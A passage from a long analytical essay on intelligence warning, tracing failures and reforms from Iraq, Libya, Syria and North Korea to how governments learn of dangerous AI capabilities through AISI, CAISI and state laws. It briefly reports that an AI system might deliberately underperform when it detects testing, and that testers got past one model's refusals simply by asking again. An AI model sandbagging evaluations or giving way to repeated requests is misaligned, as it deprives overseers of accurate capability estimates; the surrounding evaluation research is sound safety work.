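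The commissioners also "found no evidence of political pressure" on the pre-war assessments. An editorial in The New York Sun, *The Robb-Silberman Report*, treated this as clearing Bush of rushing the analysts. But Media Matters (2006), a liberal media monitoring group, quotes the commissioners' statement that they "were not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence". *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, in The Nation, also complained about this limit. The Senate intelligence committee examined policymakers' use of the intelligence in 2008. Its majority concluded that many of the administration's claims about weapons had matched the flawed intelligence but left out the disagreements, and that the intelligence did not support its claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Most of the committee's Republicans objected.

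Even the narrower finding is open to doubt. Near the end of their chapter on Iraq, the commissioners described two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute, called this the most damning evidence against the commission's conclusion. It is evidence of pressure within the CIA, but does not by itself implicate the White House. The commissioners also accepted that analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism. Analysts' assurances that nobody made them change a judgement do not settle the matter, since few would admit to having given in to pressure, and a climate can influence judgements without anyone giving orders.

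The supposed link between Iraq and al-Qaeda is a better test of the effect of political pressure. The vice-president, Dick Cheney, and many civilians at the Defense Department believed in the link, but Bakich (2019) points out in *Article Review 119* that the intelligence agencies stayed sceptical. Pressure from above therefore cannot fully explain the error about weapons. Most analysts already believed what the administration wanted to hear about weapons, so neither side had much reason to check.

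### Libya, 2003: a warning that leaders could use

Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, reconstructs the Libyan case from interviews with nine former officials, for Sokolski's project on eight weapons programmes. On the day the Iraq War began, a British intelligence officer flew to Washington with a message from Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, and one of Gaddafi's sons had told MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, that they wanted to "clear the air" about unconventional weapons. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, decided to test the offer through intelligence channels. Tenet gave the job to Steve Kappes, a senior officer in the CIA's clandestine service.

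Kappes and a British colleague met the Libyans four times between April and September. The Libyans wanted rewards first and resisted inspections. Bush told Kappes to keep talking and to concede nothing until the United States could verify that the programmes were gone.

The CIA and MI6 had meanwhile penetrated the network through which A. Q. Khan was selling enrichment technology. In autumn 2003 they learned that centrifuge parts for Libya were aboard a German-flagged ship, the *BBC China*. Seizing them would alert Khan, so Tenet first met Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in New York and showed him blueprints that Khan had sold and the CIA had stolen. On 3 October, with German and Italian consent, the ship put in at Taranto in southern Italy. Officials there removed five containers of centrifuge parts, listed in the ship's papers as "used machine parts".

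Four days later a British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence, and on 19 October the first British and American technical team arrived. The Libyans were evasive, so Kappes and his colleague returned in late November with more proof. During a second visit in December the Libyans admitted to having a nuclear weapons programme, 25 tons of mustard agent and bomb design papers from Khan. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

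This intelligence was specific enough to act on because it concerned a known cargo on a ship whose owners were in a friendly country. Tobey also credits clear instructions and short lines of communication. Very few people knew about the talks, and even Powell heard of them only in September.

There are other explanations of why Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) emphasised sanctions, and noted that Libya had approached the Clinton administration in the late 1990s, hoping to end its isolation. By Braut-Hegghammer's account, the programme had failed repeatedly for three decades, so Gaddafi was not giving up much. Kappes thought that the rapid American defeat of the Taliban in Afghanistan had impressed the Libyans. These explanations may account for Libya's decision to open talks, but not for why it refused inspections for six months and then, in October, agreed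 to a visit within days of hearing about the ship. Tobey served on Bush's National Security Council staff, and several of his witnesses ran the negotiations, so they had reason to stress their own part in the outcome, but the sequence of dates supports their account.

Before this success, the CIA had been following Khan's network since at least 1996, choosing to map it before breaking it up. Tenet argued that the network would have recovered if the CIA had cut off only the visible part. Investigators have also implicated Khan in sales to Iran and North Korea, and any that took place while the CIA watched count against the decision to wait. But the early evidence was fragmentary, and it is not clear that acting earlier would have stopped him.

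### Syria's reactor and the memory of Iraq

Israeli intelligence had known nothing of Libya's programme until the announcement. Shaken, its analysts reviewed their information on other countries in the region and came to suspect Syria.

Around 2000 Syria and North Korea had arranged to build a reactor at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. The Syrians put it inside an ordinary-looking building, with no cooling tower or external cables to give it away. American intelligence agencies watched the construction but kept their late-1990s judgement that Syria was not seeking nuclear weapons. They changed their minds only in 2007, when Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, gave the CIA photographs taken inside the building. Even then, American officials said they had only "low confidence" that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007.

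The political scientist Cullen Nutt, whose work Bakich reviews, used these two countries to test a theory about how agencies react to their own failures. In his theory, an agency that has recently missed a real programme treats the next case urgently, collecting more intelligence, taking far-fetched ideas seriously and accepting weaker proof. After a false alarm, an agency is sceptical of the next case because it fears repeating the mistake. Nutt counts only major failures, where leaders and the agency agree that there was a lapse and that it seriously harmed the country or could have. He measures urgency by comparing agencies that had similar evidence.

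By this account, the Americans were quick to see a Libyan programme because they had missed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Israelis were quick to see a Syrian programme because they had missed Libya's, while the Americans were slow to see it because of Iraq. The comparison is persuasive because the two countries had very similar information about Syria before 2007.

Nutt's argument is weaker on Libya. One of his examples of American urgency is a 2001 estimate that tied Khan to Libya's programme, but the September 11 attacks could have influenced it only if the agencies finished it in the last 16 weeks of that year. The agencies had also been interested in Khan for several years before the attacks. Bakich adds that they stayed sceptical about Iraq's links with al-Qaeda, although Nutt's argument implies that a recent failure over terrorism should have made them treat such links with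 urgency.

Memories of Iraq affected leaders and commentators too. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he declined an Israeli request to bomb the reactor because his agencies would not say that it was part of a weapons programme. Commentary's *Fool Me Once* quotes an article by the journalist Seymour Hersh, who was still reporting five months after the strike that officials knew of no solid evidence of such a programme in Syria.

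The American caution was partly reasonable, because nobody had found the plant that Syria would have needed to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel. But "low confidence" describes the quality of the evidence, and a reader can easily take it to mean the claim is unlikely. The early failure to detect the reactor had limited consequences, since Israel destroyed it before it began operating.

### Should analysts and policymakers work more closely?

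During the Clinton administration, Sokolski argued in *Fighting Proliferation with Intelligence* that policymakers and intelligence agencies should work together to decide what spies look for, because neither could do it alone. He wanted them to start from a possible future war, ask which weapons could deny the United States victory, and work backwards to what its spies should be looking for now. He conceded that intelligence agencies regarded such work as almost taboo, because they feared being dragged into policy disputes and having policymakers interpret the evidence for them.

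Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, gives the opposite advice. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, Montgomery argues that many American estimates were wrong because existing policy distorted their conclusions, and his most important recommendation is to keep intelligence work separate from the policy environment.

The Libyan case supports Sokolski's argument. Bush gave Kappes new instructions after most rounds of talks, and *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2008) says intelligence officers acted as "covert diplomats". India before 1974 also supports his argument, since the agencies had neglected a subject that no leader had asked about. Iraq partly supports Montgomery's. Syria fits neither argument neatly, because Cheney asked persistently about a Syrian programme and the analysts who resisted him turned out to be wrong.

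Bush wanted Kappes to find out whether Gaddafi was serious, and either answer would have been useful to him. On Iraq, the administration had already committed itself to one answer. Close contact between leaders and analysts probably helps when leaders explain which decisions they face and ask what evidence would change those decisions. It becomes dangerous once leaders have argued a case in public, and analysts then need control over their own wording and a way to record dissent. The four cases fit this rule better than a general call for closeness or distance, but they are too few to prove it.

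### North Korea: decades of notice, and dates that nobody gave

In 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would have a missile that could reach the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. Critics in Congress thought this complacent and created a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, to correct the analysis. The commission reported in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could have such a missile within about five years of deciding to build one, and that the United States might not learn of the decision for years. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan.

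The Rumsfeld Commission was more influential than accurate. From 1999 the agencies reported what a country could build as well as what it would probably build, and they forecast that North Korea would most likely pose an intercontinental threat by 2015. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, so the complacent forecast of 1995 had held for its full 15 years. The commission's forecast is hard to judge because it counted from a secret decision whose date nobody knows.

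The missile surprised leaders when it came. The New York Times reported that officials had told President Trump he would have at least four years to stop North Korea from building a nuclear missile that could hit an American city. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science website for general readers, Bollfrass responds that intelligence agencies had warned for decades that North Korea would get this ability at about this time. He argues that the agencies missed individual tests but succeeded at strategic warning, and that this success should count for more.

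North Korea's nuclear test of May 2009 shows that a government can misjudge the timing of a test even when it can see the preparations. American agencies had been watching the site closely and had sensors in position. But Pollack (2009), in *Surprise ≠ Intel Failure*, written just after the test, notes that the administration took none of the public steps one would expect beforehand and apparently did not tell Japan. He suspects that officials discounted the signs because they were convinced that North Korea would first wait for more plutonium. That belief resembles the one that misled analysts about China in 1964, but this time nobody prepared the public in case it was wrong, as Rusk had done. Doing so would have helped the United States assemble support for a response.

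It is much less clear whether the longer history is a response failure, because leaders had decades of notice but never an option that was both safe and likely to work. A 1994 deal froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, and later governments tried talks and sanctions. An attack would have put Seoul at risk, since the city is within range of North Korean artillery.

### Do the agencies usually exaggerate?

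Famous cases cannot show which way estimates usually err. A general who gives himself a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to grade many judgements together. It examined more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials and found that the officials were overconfident.

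Researchers have done something similar for estimates of nuclear programmes, with results that appear to conflict.

| Research | What it graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery, in Koch | American analyses of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s | Nine countries overestimated |
| Bollfrass, in Good Authority | American, British, and West and East German estimates from the Cold War | American and British estimates right well over 90 per cent of the time; underestimates ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s |
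| Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* | Close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, 1957 to 1966 | Close to 80 per cent of the testable ones right |

The ten-to-one figure comes from Bollfrass's archival research, apparently for *The Half-Lives of Others*, his 2017 doctoral dissertation at Princeton. He and Montgomery counted different things, so the figure does not flatly contradict Montgomery. If analysts write ten estimates of one country, get nine right and exaggerate in the tenth, a count by country could show an exaggerated threat, while a count by estimate would show nine successes and one error. Montgomery also chose countries that people suspected of wanting the bomb, where false alarms are more likely. His 2014 article with Adam Mount, *Misestimation*, began as a 2006 conference paper, *Misunderestimation*, in which they called the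 American record uneven, with errors in both directions.

Grades also depend on when somebody assigns them. In 2010 Montgomery doubted the American claims of 2002 about a North Korean uranium enrichment programme and counted the country among those overestimated. That November the North Koreans showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a modern hall of what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. This makes the claims look much less like an exaggeration, though it does not prove that they were right in detail.

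In Bollfrass's research, analysts did worse with programmes that were large and complex, imported much of their technology, or lacked international safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The Belfer Center's summary of *The Half-Lives of Others* adds that they did worse with countries that debated their nuclear options openly or had not formally promised to forgo nuclear weapons. The analysts' high overall score may partly reflect easy questions, since the right answer for a country with no interest in the bomb stays the same year after year.

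Bollfrass's 2021 article compared how American, British and West German intelligence services judged India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. It counted only complete assessments that an agency or joint committee had issued in its own name to senior decision-makers. These were American estimates, British Joint Intelligence Committee papers, and reports from the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. A minority of these assessments were clear overestimates.

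He tested three ideas. The first was that analysts exaggerate when a country has a rival with nuclear ambitions. This held partly for India but not for Argentina. In July 1965, after China's first test, the British committee thought that India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. Analysts' preoccupation with China later led them to underestimate India. They expected it to build weapons only if the Chinese threat grew, and they did not foresee its 1974 test. Afterwards they portrayed India as keener on weapons than it was, partly to make up for having missed the test. American analysts judged in October 1974 that India was more likely than not to build nuclear weapons, but it did not decide to build an arsenal until 1989.

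The second idea was that treaties and safeguards help analysts. They generally did, because inspectors supplied facts and a government's refusal to sign an agreement was informative. But American, British and West German analysts all assumed that India would not use foreign equipment under safeguards to make an explosive, and it did. British analysts had written that India might cheat at its Canadian reactors, but they cut the sentence before sharing the paper with their closest allies.

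The third was that more information brings more accuracy. This was true for equipment and materials. West Germany had the weakest collection of the three, but it sold nuclear technology to Argentina and understood its capabilities well. More reporting on intentions did not reliably improve accuracy. The BND avoided many errors by making few predictions, but this gave leaders little to act on. Assessments of equipment also had gaps. None of those that Bollfrass examined from before November 1983 mentions the secret enrichment plant that Argentina announced that month. A former Argentine official said his colleagues had camouflaged the plant for a visit by an American diplomat. The CIA later claimed to have known about the plant since 1981.

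Two countries are limited evidence, but the difference between capability and intention recurs in nearly every nuclear case since 1949. Miller found that American judgements of intentions went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s, which he attributes to learning from early failures. The agencies Nutt studied instead moved from one kind of error towards the other. The kind of failure may explain the difference. In 1960 the CIA quietly compared a 1958 estimate with what had happened since, whereas Iraq was a single public humiliation that mainly taught analysts not to repeat that error.

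### The offices meant to mend the chain

American leaders also responded to failures by reorganising. In 1978 the director of central intelligence created a National Intelligence Officer for Warning to watch all regions and raise an alarm even when the regional specialists disagreed. The post was meant to fix communication, and in 1990 it did. On 25 July Charles Allen, who then held the post, put the chance of Iraqi military action against Kuwait at more than 60 per cent. On 1 August he warned that an attack was imminent, and Iraq invaded the next day. The failure lay in how senior officials received the warning, which a warning officer does not control. They put more trust in Arab leaders who told them that Saddam was bluffing.

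James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the post in 2011 because he considered warning every analyst's job. This risked repeating what happened in 1974, when each office left India to "the other guy". Nobody has shown that the change caused any later surprise.

Another reform created Clapper's own position. Until 2004 the director of the CIA nominally led all the intelligence agencies but did not control most of their budgets or staff. After the attacks of 2001 Congress created a separate director to make the agencies share information and set common priorities. A small National Counterproliferation Center followed in 2005, with Silberman and Robb's support, to coordinate collection and analysis on unconventional weapons. Syria was an early test of the centre but not a very informative one, because the agencies had seen the building and would not draw the inference.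 Most of the centre's work is secret, so outsiders have little else to judge it by.

In 2007 the new director issued a set of analytic standards, the change that responded most directly to Silberman and Robb. The standards required analysts to separate evidence from assumption and state how confident they were. This makes an error like the one over Iraq harder to hide, though the confusion over "low confidence" in Syria suggests that leaders need some training in how to read the assessments.

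Britain had long had the kind of closeness that Sokolski recommended. Its Joint Intelligence Committee brings together intelligence chiefs and officials from the policy departments to agree a single assessment. Even so, an inquiry under Lord Butler found in 2004 that the government's public dossier on Iraq's weapons had left out the committee's warnings about how thin the intelligence was. Butler recommended a chair senior enough to be beyond ministers' influence. This strengthened the analysts' position but could not restore the public's trust. In August 2013 the committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons near Damascus, but the House of Commons voted against military action after a debate in which many members brought up Iraq.

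NATO depends on its members for nearly all its intelligence. After the Cold War it replaced a warning system designed to watch the Warsaw Pact's armies with one for a broader range of risks. In 2016 its members agreed to combine NATO's civilian and military intelligence staffs in one division. These reforms were meant to get warnings to all the allies at once, but each government could still disbelieve them, as France and Germany did before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

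## From 2023: who warns governments about AI, and how much time a warning gives

The analysts who followed nuclear programmes tried to find out what a foreign government was hiding. With the most advanced AI systems, the first people to know about a new capability usually work for a private company. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months outsiders knew only what the company chose to share.

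After an AI model is released, analysts have plenty of evidence about it, of a kind that nuclear analysts did not have. Customers and researchers test the model, and its developer usually publishes test results too. If the model is open-weight, which means the developer has published its trained parameters, anyone can run it and study it in private.

But satellites cannot reveal preparations for a new AI capability as American satellites did at Lop Nor. They can find a large data centre, and analysts can estimate its computing power from its electricity supply and cooling equipment, but the building looks much the same whether its computers are training a model that can break into bank networks or answering customers' questions. Although computing power limits what a developer can train, the CIA's error over Soviet uranium shows the risk of estimating an output from one input.

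Developers can be surprised too. A company learns what a general model can do by testing it after training, and may miss a capability if nobody runs the right test. Developers also have commercial reasons to exaggerate a model's abilities to investors and to play down its dangers to regulators, so officials have grounds to doubt both alarming and reassuring reports.

### What intelligence agencies can add

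American and British officials cannot count on a Chinese laboratory to tell them what it has built, but they can test a model themselves if the laboratory publishes the model's weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

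Officials can run such tests only after the laboratory publishes its model, which may be months after training it, and a laboratory can stop publishing at any time. Intelligence agencies can look for earlier evidence by estimating how many advanced chips a laboratory has, including smuggled ones. They can also try to learn whether it has a stronger unreleased model, whether it has stolen an American one, and whether its country's army plans to use its models. If AI resembles the nuclear programmes that Bollfrass studied, agencies will be better at counting chips than at predicting what a foreign government will do with a model. Almost none of their work on AI is public, so outsiders cannot check this.

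### Who must tell whom

Britain and the United States rely mainly on agreements with developers. The British government set up AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, inside its technology department in November 2023. AISI tests models before and after release and does research with some developers, including Google DeepMind under a memorandum of understanding. No law requires a company to give AISI a model or to wait for its results.

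CAISI works in a similar way. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened or no safeguards, so that testers can see abilities the safeguards might hide. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the testing can be classified.

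OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier laboratory now takes part. That overlooks Meta, which is not among the five companies named. Meta had released a model in April that scored close behind the leaders on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The centre also depends on political goodwill. Congress has not given it a permanent legal basis, and in spring 2026 the administration forced out a new director after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic.

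In August 2026 the White House added a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework covers certain closed models and apparently no open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

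Everyone else learns about a model's dangers mainly from its system card, in which the developer describes the tests it ran and the risks it found. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model, which is too late for readers to influence the release. A model that a company uses only internally may never get a card.

The European Union and some US states have made reporting compulsory. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does so. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and places its main duties on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

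| Channel | Who tells whom | By when | Binding? | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Developers give AISI access to models | Often before release, with no legal deadline | No | Ministers and cyber security officials; AISI cannot stop a release |
| CAISI | Developers give CAISI access to models | Before release under the agreements, with no legal deadline | No | Federal agencies; CAISI cannot stop a release |
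| System cards | Developers tell the public | Usually at release | Partly, under state law | The developer and its customers |
| EU AI Act | Developers tell the European Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that they will; serious incidents "without undue delay" | Yes | The Commission can demand information, impose fines and order a model's withdrawal |
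| California SB 53 | Developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident; roughly every three months for risks from internal use | Yes | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers tell the state | Within 72 hours of a safety incident | From January 2027 | The attorney general can seek fines |

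When an incident puts lives in imminent danger, California shortens its deadline to 24 hours and requires developers to alert a public safety authority. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised to report a new model's risks to the Commission by the time they put it on the market.

Almost all of these legal duties begin when a developer passes a computing threshold, releases a model or suffers an incident. Discovering a dangerous capability does not usually trigger them. If a Californian company learned during training that its model could disable a power grid, it would not have to file an incident report within 15 days, because no incident would have happened. It might mention the finding in its next summary of risks from internal use, which is the closest thing in state law to strategic warning. Officials can receive the EU's two-week notice before a model is finished,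 but they learn from it only that a large model is coming, not what it can do. Governments therefore get their earliest information about capabilities from companies that are free to withhold it.

### The 2024 plan for a single coordinator

In June 2024 a group of policy researchers proposed a system to close this gap in the United States. They called it coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, meaning capabilities that can serve both attackers and defenders. They borrowed the idea from software security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and allows time to fix it before making it public.

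The plan, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, had three roles. "Finders", who might be the developer's own staff, hired testers, government evaluators or independent researchers, would discover a capability and report it to a "coordinator". The coordinator, preferably a government office created by Congress, would judge how serious the capability was and pass serious reports to "defenders", such as the agencies responsible for protecting power grids or preventing biological attacks. Each type of threat would have a lead agency, and developers would have a legal duty to report.

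The researchers identified several reasons finders kept quiet. Companies feared that officials would leak their trade secrets. Testers could face prosecution if, for example, they got a model to reproduce classified nuclear information. Company employees who wanted to speak up had no specific legal protection, and nobody had set up an office to receive their reports.

The plan included a hypothetical case in which a developer discovers, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts the federal cyber security agency. The agency confirms the result and informs the White House while the developer guards the model more closely. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later an adversary builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect. The defence succeeds because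 nobody hostile gets the capability for a year. The plan acknowledged that defenders would need either secrecy or control over access for long enough to prepare.

Congress has not created the coordinator, and the only federal reporting duty that existed in 2024 has ended. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to send some test results to the Commerce Department. The order relied on a law that the government had previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

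Parts of the plan nevertheless exist in voluntary form. NIST describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, and the TRAINS Taskforce lets specialists from other agencies contribute. These arrangements resemble the proposal's coordinator and defenders, though there is no public evidence that officials took the idea from it. California law protects some AI company employees who report serious dangers. The main missing pieces are a duty to report a capability when it is discovered and a public list of which agency must respond to which threat.

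### How testers can notice too late

None of these channels helps if testers miss the capability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how that happens. The model puts all dangers on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in the paper's examples, and harder tests detect more severe dangers. The model assumes that a test can miss a capability an AI system has, but never gives a false positive. Testers take the most severe danger they have detected as their estimate, so the true danger is never lower than the estimate and is usually higher.

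How much greater depends on the sensitivity of the tests, r, which is the rate at which testers detect dangers at each point on the scale. Suppose that a government has set a danger threshold and that a system has passed it by d levels. If r is constant, the chance that testers have noticed is

1 − e^(−r × d)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. When a system is one level past the threshold, testers have an 86 per cent chance of having noticed if r is 2, but only 39 per cent if r is 0.5. If sensitivity varies along the scale, the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level takes the place of r × d.

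The same quantity determines the bias, the average amount by which testers underestimate the danger. If sensitivity stays constant, the bias soon settles at 1 ÷ r, which is half a level when r is 2 and two levels when r is 0.5. Bova and colleagues compare two invented testing programmes with these rates, one four times as sensitive as the other. They set the danger threshold at level 5 and let the danger rise by one level per time step.

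| What testers cover | Stronger programme | Weaker programme |
|---|---|---|
| All levels equally | Average lag 0.5 steps; almost no chance of missing the crossing | Average lag 1.5 steps; just under 10 per cent chance of missing it |
| Very little above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps; about 10 per cent | 1.27 steps; 40 per cent |
| Very little above level 6, with the threshold set higher than that | About 1 step; over 80 per cent | About 1 step; over 80 per cent |

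The weaker programme's average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when its coverage gets worse, because the average includes only the crossings that testers eventually notice, and they have become much more likely to miss late crossings entirely. An official who watched the average lag could think that monitoring had improved when the chance of missing a crossing entirely had quadrupled.

Bias grows when testers have few good tests around the level that systems have currently reached, while lag grows when they have few just above the threshold. Testers who work only on the threshold may not see a system approaching it, leaving ministers no time to prepare a policy. If they work only on the current level, they choose their next tests using past estimates that were already too low, and the errors accumulate. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. They add that starting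 late costs more, since testers must do the same work in less time and with less idea of how fast the danger is growing.

Competition makes both problems worse. Companies that race to release products allow less time for testing and spend less on tests for dangers that have not appeared yet. In one simulation, generous early funding keeps the estimates accurate for a while, and then a large bias appears just past the threshold. The earlier accuracy would have reassured observers until it stopped being relevant. Rapid progress has a similar effect, because a jump between models leaves fewer intermediate systems to learn from. A system may also underperform deliberately if it can tell it is being tested.

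Two more of the barriers on their list arise after testers have found something. Developers may dismiss the first alarming results as errors and then work to justify dismissing them. Or they may report only the risk that remains after safeguards are added, even though nobody knows how well the safeguards will hold up. In both cases the testers have noticed the risk in time, but they or their readers mishandle the result.

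The model's numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations and could not work out how sensitive they were. The model also places all dangers on one scale and assumes that tests never raise false alarms, though real dangers vary in more than one way and real tests sometimes do raise them. Leaving out false alarms removes the problem that troubled Grabo and Betts, that leaders stop listening after too many warnings. A minister cannot use the model to work out how late today's warnings are, but it does explain why a good record with mild dangers is little evidence of how severe ones will be handled.

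### How far behind the open-weight models are

A warning is most useful while the capability exists only in closed models, which users reach through the developer's service. The developer can then monitor users, ban some of them and withdraw the model. Once an open-weight model can do the same thing, people can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines. The gap between the best closed and open models therefore roughly measures the response window, the time between a capability's discovery and its spread beyond anyone's control.

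AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Testers gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could manage to some that require ten years' experience in cyber security. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. In the simulation AISI describes in most detail, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

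The estimate of four to seven months comes from these results. It fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model that AISI tested. V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best. The stronger open model matters more to a government because attackers can choose which one to download. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, and they lacked the active defenders found in well-protected organisations. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

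Epoch AI measures general ability by combining many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it put the average gap between open and closed models since January at four months, compared with the three months it had found in October 2025. Its *Open-weight models* gives its newest figure for hacking, from 16 October 2026. GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

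| Source and date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The table does not show a clear trend. By AISI's figures, the gap in hacking narrowed during the year to July. The October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but Epoch AI used different tests, so the figure does not prove that the gap has widened again. The figures for general ability are smaller and rose slightly. They are also less precise than they look. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later.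 Some of that error probably affects all the models alike, and an average over several models is steadier, but a minister should not plan around a difference of one month.

All these estimates also measure only past delays, the time open models took to match closed models that are already several months old. After the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat them. Catching up could take longer than seven months if the advances depended on computing power that open developers lack, or less if those developers can train on the closed models' answers.

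Cost will not slow the spread much. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

### Fitting a response into the window

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government needs one month to get a warning to ministers, two months for them to decide what to do, and three months to carry out the decision, for a total of six months. If open models are seven months behind, the government finishes with a month to spare. If they are four months behind, anyone can download the capability when the government is only one month into carrying out its decision.

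The published gap runs from one model's release to another's, while the government's clock starts when officials learn of the capability. The time they really have is

open-weight gap + notice before release − delay in noticing after release

If a developer tells officials about a capability two months before release, a four-month gap gives them six months, which is just enough time to respond. If nobody notices the capability until six weeks after release, a seven-month gap leaves them five and a half months, and the same response is late. In the model above, the weaker testing programme detected a crossing 1.5 steps late on average. If each step took three months, that delay would be four and a half months, and open models four months behind would have the capability before officials knew it existed.

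Governments can also shorten their own part. If ministers agree in advance which test results will lead to which actions, they might decide in two weeks instead of two months. That would cut the response to four and a half months, which is still longer than the shorter window. Starting the practical work as soon as ministers have the warning, while they are still deciding about more drastic measures, would cut it to four months. This is reasonable for steps that do little harm if the warning is wrong, such as repairing known weaknesses in hospital networks, but less so for costly or irreversible steps like banning a product.

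A late response can still prevent some of the harm, because attackers also need time to learn what a new model can do. But the window for a response can also close without an open release, if a thief takes a closed model's parameters or a rival company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

Some defenders have much less than four months. In a report dated 29 October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish fixes before shipping them in an update, so an attacker can study a fix to learn what was wrong. A government that allowed three months to carry out its decision would need software makers to deliver their updates far faster than that.

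## January 2025: DeepSeek and the surprise in Washington

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, surprised Washington with work it had largely described in public. It released two open-weight models, V3 at the end of December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term. A week later American technology shares fell steeply, and officials wanted to know how a Chinese company under American chip controls had come so close to the best American companies.

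### What DeepSeek built

V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a fragment of text), so it is much cheaper to train and run than a model of the same size that uses them all. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company claimed that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

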